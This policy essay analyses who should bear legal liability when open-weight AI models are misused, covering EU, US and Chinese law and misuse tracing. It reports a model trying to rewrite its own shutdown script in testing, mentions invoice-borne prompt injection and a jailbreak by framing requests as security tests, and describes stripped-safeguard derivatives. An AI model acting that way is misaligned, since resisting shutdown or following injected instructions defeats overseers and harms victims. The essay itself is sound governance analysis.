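Chinese courts may hold companies liable for not following some of this advice. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of software-based generative AI services liable for harm only if they are proven to be at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the more care developers and providers owe compared with users. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a body. A judge deciding whether a company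 was at fault could reasonably ask whether it followed the framework. A victim of faulty software may still find it easier to win in Europe, where the new directive requires no proof of fault.

One Chinese copyright ruling went further than most Western law in holding a host responsible. Users of an AI image platform had trained and shared small add-on models that produced pictures of the superhero Ultraman. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping them infringe copyright, because it should have known what they were doing and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The damages were only 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. The platform also ran the training service, so a site that only stores files might have avoided liability.

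Beijing could still regulate publication directly. Cheung and Wang think it may introduce "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed all three releases.

### Where the gaps are

The table lists the main civil and regulatory duties as of December 2026, including those under the European directive that is about to apply and the New York law that takes effect in January. It leaves out ordinary criminal law, which applies to everyone.

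| Party | EU AI Act and hosting rules | EU product liability | US tort law | US statutes | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and data summary; full duties for systemic risk. Gap: no duty to give downloaders test results for smaller open models | Strict liability if the release is commercial. Gap: no ruling on free releases by companies | Reasonable care. Gap: a stranger's crime may end liability | Risk reports above 10^26 operations; no deceptive claims. Gap: no duty to look for misuse of copies | Duties for its public services. Gap: only guidance on publishing weights |
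| Host that stores weights | Must act on notice of illegal content. Gap: no duty to pass on safety warnings | Usually none | Gap: may be immune under Section 230 | Removal of intimate images. Gap: the models that make them | May be liable if it should have known of infringement; otherwise guidance |
| Host that runs models | Transparency duties if it offers its own chatbot. Gap: unclear duties if it only sells access to others' models | Possible, if it sells the service as its own | Reasonable care; Section 230 protection is doubtful | No deceptive claims. Gap: no general duty to monitor for misuse | Full duties if it serves the public |
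| Modifier | Model duties only after a very large change. Gap: cheap fine-tunes that weaken safeguards | Strict liability after a substantial change, if it supplies the result commercially | Reasonable care. Gap: many modifiers are anonymous | Gap: nothing specific to cheap fine-tunes | Gap: mostly guidance unless it offers a public service |
| Deployer | Transparency now; high-risk duties from December 2027. Gap: the delay | Strict liability if it sells the product as its own | Reasonable care; few excuses based on who made the model | Fair and honest dealing with consumers | Full duties if it serves the public |
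| Private user | Gap: almost none | None | Reasonable care. Gap: may be unable to pay | Must not publish intimate images without consent | Must not remove AI labels maliciously |
| Independent evaluator | No general duty to test | None for testing alone | Reasonable care | Gap: no reliable protection for good-faith testing | Gap: regular professional testing is incomplete |

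## Dividing responsibility after misuse

Even where the law lets a victim sue, someone has to work out what happened. An investigator can start by asking the company that hosts a model for its records, but if the model is open-weight, there may be no such company. Judges and legislators also have considerable discretion over how to divide damages among the parties.

### Tracing what happened

An investigator needs to know which model and version the attacker used, who had changed it, who ran it, which tools it could use, who could have prevented the harm, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

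| Question | Useful evidence | If a host ran the model | If it ran on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | A model name in the attacker's files or network traffic | The host's records | Missing, unless police seize the machine or the attacker left a trace |
| Which version? | The file's hash, or a dated record of what the host was running | Available if the host keeps such records | Missing without the file |
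| Who changed it? | Upload accounts, records of descent, comparison of weights | The host has the file but may not know who made it | Often missing even with the file, since most uploaders name no parent model |
| Who ran it? | Account details, payments, IP addresses | An account, which the attacker may have stolen | Perhaps an IP address, often of a rented or hijacked machine |
| Which tools? | The agent program's logs and credentials | The deployer's logs, if it kept any | The victim's logs show what the agent did, but not what else it could have done |
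| Who could have prevented it? | The answers above, plus the price of each precaution | Mostly available | Mostly limited to what the victim could have done |

Good figures on how often this evidence is missing are hard to find, but scans of privately run models that are visible to outsiders give some idea. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers that ran models with Ollama and accepted connections from strangers. They found 175,000 in 130 countries, and about half of the machines could run code and interact with other systems, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. TechInformed reports that the researchers often had trouble linking these machines to an accountable owner. Models on computers that refuse outside connections are even harder to trace, because a scan won't find them. An exposed machine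 can also mislead investigators, because a stranger may have used it and the owner may have done nothing worse than choose a careless setting.

Sometimes the attack itself shows which model was used. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software called LameHug in emails sent to government bodies by someone posing as a ministry official. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that the software contacted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API. The model wrote commands for surveying the infected computer and stealing data from it. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to use a language model in this way.

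Software that calls a hosted model has to name the model, so investigators could identify both the model and its host. Nothing suggests that anyone had altered the model. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. The tracing went unusually well, but it led to people who will never pay compensation. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, the malware might have revealed only the server's address.

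Attacks using ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools, have left much less complete evidence. Attackers have used it since August 2026 against banks, hospitals and governments. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it works with any model, including Claude and GPT, but that the FBI mostly found DeepSeek's Flash models on the attackers' systems. The FBI explained that these models are capable and cheap, and show no visible guardrails when someone describes the work as a security test. This identifies the model family but not the version, and the attackers could have run the weights themselves or bought access from a host.

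Even the account name in a host's records may lead to a victim instead of the person responsible for the misuse. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys to other people's AI accounts, then using those accounts to pay for the search for more keys.

For any single attack, the public usually learns even less. On 22 October, the European Commission detected an intrusion that reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the use of a publicly available AI tool without naming it, and that the press named ARTEX. No public account has identified the model. It can also be unclear whether AI played any part. In mid-November, a series of outages hit American companies and agencies as the FBI issued its warning.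 People wondered whether ARTEX was involved, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a connection.

The FBI has published 102 IP addresses and a set of technical traces that ARTEX leaves behind (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). These help defenders recognise and block an attack. They are less helpful for dividing responsibility, because an IP address identifies a machine rather than a person, and the traces don't show which model was connected to ARTEX.

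When a legitimate business runs the agent, its logs are probably the best evidence. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should use the record of instructions, plans and actions to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and it agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log would show whether the agent ever asked him about the money. But a log may incriminate the party that keeps it, so a deployer shouldn't benefit from failing to keep proper logs. Courts could assume that the missing record would have counted against the deployer.

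### What prevention would have cost

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the autumn attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking programs like ARTEX were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But the attackers weren't exploiting any new kind of weakness, and Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, and so fairly easy to detect.

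This suggests that the victims could often have prevented the harm at low cost. Suppose a firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $10 million. For $50,000 a year, it could add a second step to its logins and look for forgotten passwords, which would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Its expected annual loss would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. Because that $150,000 reduction is more than the precautions cost, the firm would be careless not to take them.

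Skipping the precaution may have been reasonable a year earlier. If the chance of a break-in was then only 0.2 per cent, and the precaution would have cut it to 0.05 per cent, the firm would have spent $50,000 to reduce its expected losses by $15,000. A tenfold increase in attacks makes the same decision careless.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to act. For most of the attacks that the British agency describes, that would be the organisation with the forgotten password. This seems harsh, because other people helped make the precaution necessary by publishing models and hacking programs. Calabresi's principle is about reducing the total cost of accidents, and a government that finds the result unfair could help small firms pay for security.

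Looking at one victim at a time also understates the value of developers' precautions. Suppose the developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that lowers each firm's risk by 0.05 percentage points. That is worth $5,000 to one firm, so a court with a single victim before it would compare the developer's $2 million with the firm's $50,000 and blame the firm. But if 1,000 firms face the same risk, the safeguard is worth $5 million. Both precautions are then worth taking, and a rule that puts the whole loss on the firms gives the developer no reason to take its own.

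### Other ways to decide who pays

Dries Buytaert would hold each party responsible for the choices it controlled, so several could answer for one incident. In *Responsibility follows control*, he compares AI models with his own project, Drupal. Someone who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website answers for the fraud, while the project answers for how it handles security flaws in its code. One practical advantage of this principle is that the party that made a choice often has the records of it. But while the principle can show that a developer and a deployer both made bad choices, it can't show how much each should pay.

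In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued that strict liability should apply to advanced AI, much as it already does to blasting with explosives in American courts. Under a negligence rule, a developer that ran every sensible test is not liable for harm from the risk that remains, so it can ignore that risk when deciding whether to publish a model. Strict liability would make the developer take that risk into account.

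Strict liability could deter worthwhile releases of free models, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. Suppose a release would produce $100 million in public benefits and $20 million in harm, and the developer would receive $5 million of the benefits. The release is worth $80 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it. Strict liability is therefore better suited to a small class of releases, such as models that give serious help with weapons in a worst-case test. Blycha and colleagues add that companies deploying agents couldn't manage strict liability without insurance, and that courts would struggle to trace who was liable. Both problems are worse for a developer whose model runs on strangers' computers.

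Nobel and colleagues worry that liability will push developers to keep their models closed. In their draft, they argue that open developers should never face a stricter standard than closed ones. They would place liability on organisations rather than individual contributors, and adjust it to each organisation's capacity, so that Meta would answer for more than a university laboratory. They also point out that openness already helps people who sue, because lawyers can search a published model and its documentation for faults that a closed developer could keep secret.

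Open and closed developers can meet the same standard with different precautions. Since an open developer can't correct its model after release, it would have to test more thoroughly beforehand to be equally careful. Requiring both to monitor their users would amount to a ban on open weights.

Nobel and colleagues propose that users, including the firms that deploy a model, should have a "duty to inquire" that would grow with the risk of the use and with how accessible the information is. Someone building a recipe app might only have to read the model card, while a hospital would have to evaluate the model properly. A user who ignored a documented danger would bear more of the liability. Projects could help by attaching standard risk labels that describe a model's known limits and unsuitable uses.

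This duty is sensible for honest deployers, though criminals will ignore it. Under the draft, users without technical expertise should also follow bug trackers and security notices, which is a lot to expect of a dentist with a booking chatbot. The duty also depends on developers publishing useful information. Many model cards contain no real safety results, and a deployer could read one of those, learn nothing and claim to have inquired. For risky uses, a card without such results should count as a warning, and the deployer should have to run its own tests or choose another model.

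### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in the 1990s.

Several parties play a part in an ARTEX attack on a bank. DeepSeek can argue that the attackers could have used another company's model. The programmer who wrote ARTEX has denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and has taken it down, though copies and a commercial version still circulate. The people who maintain those copies can argue that security testers use them too. The bank left a password where an agent could find it, but it is also the victim. Each argument has some merit, but accepting them all would leave only the attackers answerable, and nobody may ever find them.

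Better records would solve part of the problem. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm, and using it to divide the blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. They want to stop people from avoiding blame by pointing to an AI system's independence. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and it sends out other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful instruction and the agents can't be sued, so they would use the graph to examine the human choices behind the system, such as which safety checks to include. The graph would be hard to draw for a model run on a private machine, which leaves little evidence.

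Even complete records wouldn't always settle who is responsible. Suppose four developers publish equally capable models, and a gang uses one of them in an attack. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its model would have changed nothing, because the gang would have used one of the other three. Yet the attack would have been impossible if all four had withheld their models. Dividing the blame by tracing causes doesn't work well here. It is easier to give each party a definite duty in advance, such as testing a model before release, and then check whether the party fulfilled it. A developer that skipped the test can't excuse itself by pointing to what its competitors published.

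### One theft, three versions

Suppose thieves use an open-weight model to take $1 million from a building firm's payroll account. They might do it in any of three ways:

- They run the model unchanged on their own computer. It discovers that the payroll login needs only a password, which an employee had used on another site.
- The original model refuses to help, so they download a derivative that a hobbyist has stripped of its refusals and advertised for hacking.
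- The firm's accountants have connected the model to the payroll account and let it make payments without approval. The thieves hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent pays them.

The thieves are liable every time. The table shows who else would answer for the loss.

| Principle | Unchanged model | Stripped derivative | Careless tool access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | The firm, for its weak login; the developer if it released the model carelessly | The hobbyist; the firm; the developer if it never tested for this | The accountants |
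| Cheapest prevention | The firm | The firm, or the hobbyist, who could have chosen not to advertise it | The accountants |
| Strict liability for dangerous releases | The developer, if the model counts as dangerous | The hobbyist, and the developer if the original counts as dangerous | Probably nobody, as the danger came from the payment powers |
| Equal treatment and a duty to inquire | The developer, if a closed developer would be liable for the same lack of care | The same; the hobbyist may get some protection as an individual | The accountants, especially if they ignored published warnings |

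Responsibility is easiest to assign to the careless accountants, because they chose the agent's powers and could have stopped the theft by having a person approve payments, as the FBI now recommends. Only strict liability for releases fails to hold them responsible, because it focuses on the model, and the problem was what someone had connected it to.

The principles differ most in their results when the model is unchanged. Depending on the principle, the firm might bear the whole loss or recover all of it from the developer. If the firm is large enough to manage its own security, it should probably bear most of the loss, given what the British agency found. The answer would be different if the thieves had emptied a pensioner's savings account, because her bank could have prevented the loss much more easily than she could, by delaying an unusual payment.

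In the case of the stripped derivative, the hobbyist seems the most blameworthy party after the thieves, but a hobbyist is likely to be anonymous or unable to pay $1 million.

### When the person most at fault can't pay

Suppose a court awards a victim $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the user, 20 per cent to the deployer and 10 per cent to the host, but the user is insolvent. Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim gets $300,000. Under joint liability, the victim can demand the full $1 million from either the deployer or the host, and may recover it all if one of them can pay. If the deployer and host then divide the user's share in proportion to their own fault, the deployer will pay about $667,000 and the host about $333,000.

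A host with a tenth of the fault would then pay a third of the damages. Joint liability encourages victims to look for the richest company with any fault, and hosts might respond by dropping useful models or demanding identification from everyone. But under separate liability, the victim, who did nothing wrong, loses $700,000.

Many American states impose joint liability only on parties above a certain share of the fault, often about half. That wouldn't help here, because only the insolvent user is above that share. A better compromise would be to make a party jointly liable if its job included guarding against this kind of wrongdoing. The accountants who controlled the payroll agent would then owe the full loss, while a site that merely stored the model would owe at most its own share.

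### When nobody can be found

Neither rule helps if the only people at fault are anonymous criminals. The victim then has to get the money from somewhere else.

**Insurance** is the quickest source of compensation, because a firm with its own cyber policy can claim without identifying the attacker. Insurers can also require cheap precautions, such as a second login step, before offering cover. Liability insurance for developers and deployers would ensure that a party found at fault can pay, but anonymous modifiers won't buy it.

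Insurers may struggle with attacks that hit many customers at once. If 1,000 firms each have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million, an insurer should expect five claims a year, costing $50 million. It could cover them by charging each firm $60,000, which would raise $60 million. But if one automated campaign breaks into 100 of the firms in a month, the claims come to $1 billion. Some policies also exclude certain state-backed attacks, as Lloyd's of London has required of standalone cyber policies in its market since 2023. States are among the suspected users of both LameHug and ARTEX.

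A compensation fund could pay victims who have no insurance. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, with money from a levy on motor insurers. An AI fund could collect a levy from companies that run models for customers, whether the models are open or closed, since attackers use both. If those companies together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, enough to pay 5,000 victims $20,000 each.

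The levy would miss people who run models at home, so honest customers of hosted services would pay for some harm they had no part in. A fund could also make everyone else less careful if it paid too readily. It would be best to limit payouts to individuals and perhaps small charities, leave larger organisations to buy insurance, and let the fund recover its money from any wrongdoer identified later.

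**Incident reports** can prevent later losses and make it easier to assign responsibility for those that still occur, though they don't compensate anyone. Once an agency has described how attackers hide instructions in invoices, a deployer can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. A useful report would include the model and version, if known, whether it ran on a host's servers or a private machine, the tools involved, and the weakness exploited. It should also list what investigators couldn't find out, which would eventually show how often private use prevents them from establishing what happened.

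Organisations have reasons to keep such reports vague, since the details may embarrass them or help someone sue. American aviation has dealt with this by giving the job to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses and removes the names before sharing the lessons. A similar body for AI could take reports from hosts, deployers and victims. It would have to leave serious crimes and actual injuries to the police and the courts, because promising confidentiality in those cases would deprive victims of the evidence they need.

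## A worked allocation for three models

A rule that suits a homework helper could be dangerous for a model that can help someone make a weapon, so anyone drafting a policy has to consider the seven acts for particular models. Several groups have published schemes that match a model's openness to its risk. These schemes are more useful for deciding which models to publish than who may do what with them afterwards.

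### Schemes that tie openness to risk

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers only. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

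To choose a zone, the developer weighs four dimensions together:

- deployment environment: where people will run the model, and under what oversight;
- threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to well-funded attackers;
- enabling capability: what a well-resourced party could get out of it by fine-tuning;
- societal resilience: how well a society could withstand the harm and recover.

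A release becomes unacceptable when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is good at finding software flaws might be too risky to release today but acceptable in three years, if software makers have learned to repair flaws faster by then.

No formula assigns a model to a zone, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could pick the convenient one. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it varies between countries, while a published model becomes available in all of them on the same day. Developers could publish very little if the least prepared country determined the limit, but if they judged by their own country, people elsewhere would face risks that nobody had assessed for them.

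*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 report by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of access based on how safe a model has been shown to be. Most models would stay open. Only credentialed researchers could download the weights of riskier models with clear scientific value, and they would apply for them much as they now do for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with these models in a sandbox without getting a copy. A model too dangerous for any tier would not be released. The report doesn't define the tiers, and it leaves government safety institutes to set the thresholds.

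An older scheme is better at assigning responsibilities. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. It lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse, and names the party that should lead on each. For example, developers filter training data, hosts moderate uploads, and companies that build applications add filters suited to their products. But it doesn't settle which models are too dangerous to publish.

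All three groups start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. They want options between fully open and fully closed release, and duties for parties other than the developer. None of them settles who should pay when a stranger modifies a model to do harm, and Concordia AI and Z.ai explicitly treat this as an open question.

Most of these groups also have something to gain. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, and in August it was promoting GLM-5.3 as a rival to the best Western models in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). The framework presents that model's staged release as good practice, although subscribers could use the hosted version from the first day. Concordia AI describes itself as independent, but it also evaluates models for developers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek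 commissioned one such evaluation. Partnership on AI has large AI companies among its members, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft. Their warning that checking models before upload could turn a host into a publisher is fair, but it also suits hosts. The Centre for Future Generations has no model to sell, but as a policy institute it has some reason to favour more policy.

Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek's model also casts doubt on part of its own framework. The framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks because there was no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. In the evaluation, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters and 40 per cent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source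 AI* (2026). Downloaded weights lack those filters. This is only one test, but it is a reason to add loss of control to the list.

DeepSeek published its own scheme on 3 December 2026. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the strongest open-weight one (level L1) under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats it (L2) needs further analysis, mitigation and approval from an ethics committee. If the model also matches the leading closed models in any area (L3), DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it has documented a safety margin below its red lines. It tests every candidate without the filters used on its hosted service, a less demanding test than malicious fine-tuning.

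The policy is more definite than the other schemes, but DeepSeek's own staff sit on the committee and the company records the safety margin internally. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an earlier article by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel on OpenAI's gpt-oss, made the general objection that without a shared standard, the public can only take each developer's word. A developer can also change its mind. By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

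### Three invented models

Suppose a regulator has to set rules for three text models:

- The small model has 8 billion weights, runs on a laptop and is two years behind the frontier. Malicious fine-tuning got nothing from it that people couldn't find with a search engine.
- The near-frontier model has 600 billion weights and is five months behind the best closed models. Its developer and outside auditors both trained it to do harm, and it stayed below their limits for weapons and hacking.
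- The dangerous model is the same size. In a trial, novices who used a maliciously fine-tuned version planned a mass-casualty biological attack far better than novices with any other available tool. The developer hasn't published the weights.

The small model is green. The near-frontier model is yellow until the outside tests are finished and green afterwards. The dangerous model is red.

The tables give one reasonable set of rules for each model. These rules go beyond what most laws now require. An asterisk marks a condition that nobody can enforce once the weights are public. Some conditions cover only sales and uploads to large hosts, where a regulator can enforce them. Ordinary criminal law applies to every user.

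### The small model

| Act | Who may do it | On what condition | Who checks | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Anyone | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| Evaluate | Anyone | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| Run | Anyone | None beyond ordinary law | Police, after a complaint | The user |
| Modify | Anyone | Before selling a new version or uploading it to a large host, publish safety scores for it and the original | Large hosts and customers | The modifier |
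| Redistribute | Anyone | On large hosts, name the original and keep its licence and warnings | Large hosts | The uploader |
| Remove safeguards | Anyone | On large hosts, label the altered version | Large hosts | The uploader |
| Connect to tools | Anyone | Use limits, logs and human approval if the agent could seriously harm outsiders* | Regulators for businesses; tool owners for their own systems | The deployer |

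People with very different views could accept nearly all of this allocation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, for example, would never let the public download frontier weights, but it favours open weights and anonymous use for small teaching models.

The likely dispute is over whether hobbyists who modify the model must run the safety tests. People who prioritize access would exempt them, because a student who has to run the tests may decide not to share the model at all. But a careless fine-tune can end up in a product for children, so people who prioritize caution would keep the requirement. A host could run the tests automatically when someone uploads a model, which would take little compute for a model this small and remove most of the objection to testing.

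The asterisk on tools doesn't mean the regulator should have stopped the release. A private user can skip the logs and approvals, but a weak model can do little that a simple script couldn't, and the bank or email provider still controls its own systems.

### The near-frontier model

| Act | Who may do it | On what condition | Who checks | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Approved auditors before release, anyone afterwards | Auditors keep the weights secure until release | The developer | The auditor |
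| Evaluate | Auditors and a state institute before release, anyone afterwards | The developer gives them full access and at least 20 business days, and publishes their conclusions | The regulator | The developer |
| Run | Anyone | Hosts that run the model watch for attacks and close abusive accounts | The regulator | The host |
| Modify | Anyone | As for the small model; companies that make large changes also repeat the tests for dangerous abilities | Large hosts; the regulator for large changes | The modifier |
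| Redistribute | Anyone | On large hosts, name the exact parent version and pass on later warnings | Large hosts | The uploader, or a host that withholds a warning |
| Remove safeguards | Anyone | On large hosts, label the altered version | Large hosts | The uploader |
| Connect to tools | Anyone | Use limits, logs and human approval if the agent could seriously harm outsiders* | Regulators for businesses; tool owners for their own systems | The deployer |

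Reasonable people would disagree most about this model, because failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Someone who puts access first would set a deadline for evaluation and publish the model if the testers had found nothing by then, because otherwise an overcautious institute could delay a useful model forever. Someone who puts caution first would wait until the testers were satisfied. A deadline that testers can extend only by pointing to a specific worrying result seems fair to both.

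They would also disagree about running the model. The cautious person would make hosts check every customer's identity. That is hard to justify when the model has no known dangerous ability and an attacker could run it privately anyway.

The argument over removing safeguards is more evenly balanced. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He has a point, since defenders often need a model that will discuss attacks. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Someone who agrees with Papadatos might forbid sharing copies without safeguards except for research, but that condition would need an asterisk everywhere except on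 large hosts. A label is probably enough for a model that stayed below the limits even after malicious training.

A cautious regulator might prefer approved downloads to full publication, as *Beyond the Binary* suggests for riskier models. This works only if few organisations are approved. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of leaking the weights, 20 organisations have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak, but 1,000 have a 99 per cent chance. A leak of medical records is serious but may leave most of the archive safe, whereas one leaked copy of a model gives everyone the whole model. A developer that wants thousands of users should either host the model itself or accept that it is in effect publishing the weights.

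### The dangerous model

| Act | Who may do it | On what condition | Who checks | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The developer's safety staff, approved auditors and a state institute | They work on secured machines and take no copies* | The state institute | The developer, and whoever took a copy |
| Evaluate | The same people | They keep dangerous results confidential* | The state institute | The tester |
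| Run | Vetted organisations, such as vaccine laboratories, on the developer's computers | Every user has a name, a stated purpose and logged prompts* | The developer, with inspections by the state institute | The customer; the developer if it vetted carelessly |
| Modify | The developer, for itself or for a vetted customer | It retests each version before anyone uses it* | The state institute | The developer |
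| Redistribute | The developer, to the state institute only | The institute keeps the weights secure* | An independent inspector | The developer or the institute, whichever lost them |
| Remove safeguards | The developer and approved testers | They work in isolation and delete the altered version afterwards* | The state institute | The developer |
| Connect to tools | Vetted customers | A person approves every order for materials and every use of laboratory equipment* | The developer and the equipment's owner | The customer |

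Every condition in the table has an asterisk. If the developer published the weights, it could only ask people to follow these conditions. The main decision is therefore whether to publish the weights, and the developer should not.

Delaying publication by five months matters when the potential harm is this large, even if a foreign rival then publishes something similar. Suppose publication would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, or about 42 over five months. Meanwhile, vaccine researchers can get most of the benefit through the hosted service, and governments could use the time to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers more strictly.

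A better argument for access concerns who may use the hosted version. The access-first choice would be to admit any university or clinic that passed published checks, including those in poorer countries, because a short list would favour institutions the developer already knows. The cautious choice would be to admit only the state institute, and perhaps to delete the weights after testing so that nobody could steal them. It seems sensible to start with a small number of laboratories that have a specific need, and to give those turned away a right of appeal.

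The developer might also remove the dangerous knowledge and release the modified model. DeepSeek's policy lists removing a dangerous ability as one option when the remaining risk is unacceptable, along with pausing the release or switching to another version, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The modified model would count as a new one, and testers would have to try to restore the removed knowledge before anyone rated it green.

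### If a published model becomes more dangerous

Suppose the regulator lets the developer publish the near-frontier model. Eight months later, a university group finds that fine-tuning it on a new dataset makes it seriously helpful with biological weapons. The weights haven't changed, but the model is now red. Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise that the response then has to come from everyone around the model. They don't set out the steps, but a workable procedure might go like this:

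1. **Report.** The researchers tell the developer and the state institute privately. To avoid relying on luck, the developer also repeats its worst-case tests every six months with the latest methods, and whenever attackers find a new way to misuse a similar hosted model.
2. **Confirm.** The institute repeats the result on the official file within a week, and the researchers hold back the dataset.
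3. **Warn defenders.** The institute tells health agencies, DNA suppliers and large hosts before it tells the public, because an announcement also tells attackers which file to look for.
4. **Withdraw.** On an agreed day, hosts that run the model close it to the public. Hosts that store it take down the original and every derivative they can trace, and leave a notice explaining why.
5. **Replace.** The developer offers a safer model. Businesses that already hold copies delete them by a set date or lock them away.
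6. **Review.** The institute publishes what the original tests missed, without the dangerous details, and other developers add it to their own tests.

Partnership on AI wanted developers and hosts to agree in advance on when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence. That is sensible for withdrawal, because hosts would otherwise argue about the criteria during an emergency. Changing the licence would achieve much less, since people with old copies can keep using them under the old terms or ignore both licences.

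A developer that tested properly and reported promptly shouldn't be punished just because someone later found a danger, since that would discourage developers from retesting. A developer should answer for hiding a result or delaying a report, and a host should answer for continuing to offer the model after the agreed date.

Withdrawing the model would stop most newcomers from getting it, but anyone who had saved the weights could still run them on a rented server. Cloud companies could scan their machines for known copies, though they would need permission to read customers' files and would miss altered versions. The main remaining protection against people who already have the model is outside AI, such as a DNA supplier that refuses the order.

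The regulator should also stop using a withdrawn model as the baseline for later releases and judge each new release against the absolute limit. Under DeepSeek's scheme, a model slightly weaker than the withdrawn one would count as L1 and could be released under standard procedures, even though the withdrawn model had turned out to be dangerous. Publishing the weaker model might add little for attackers who already have the stronger one, but it could add a lot if it ran on a laptop or put the dangerous ability back on hosts that had just removed it.
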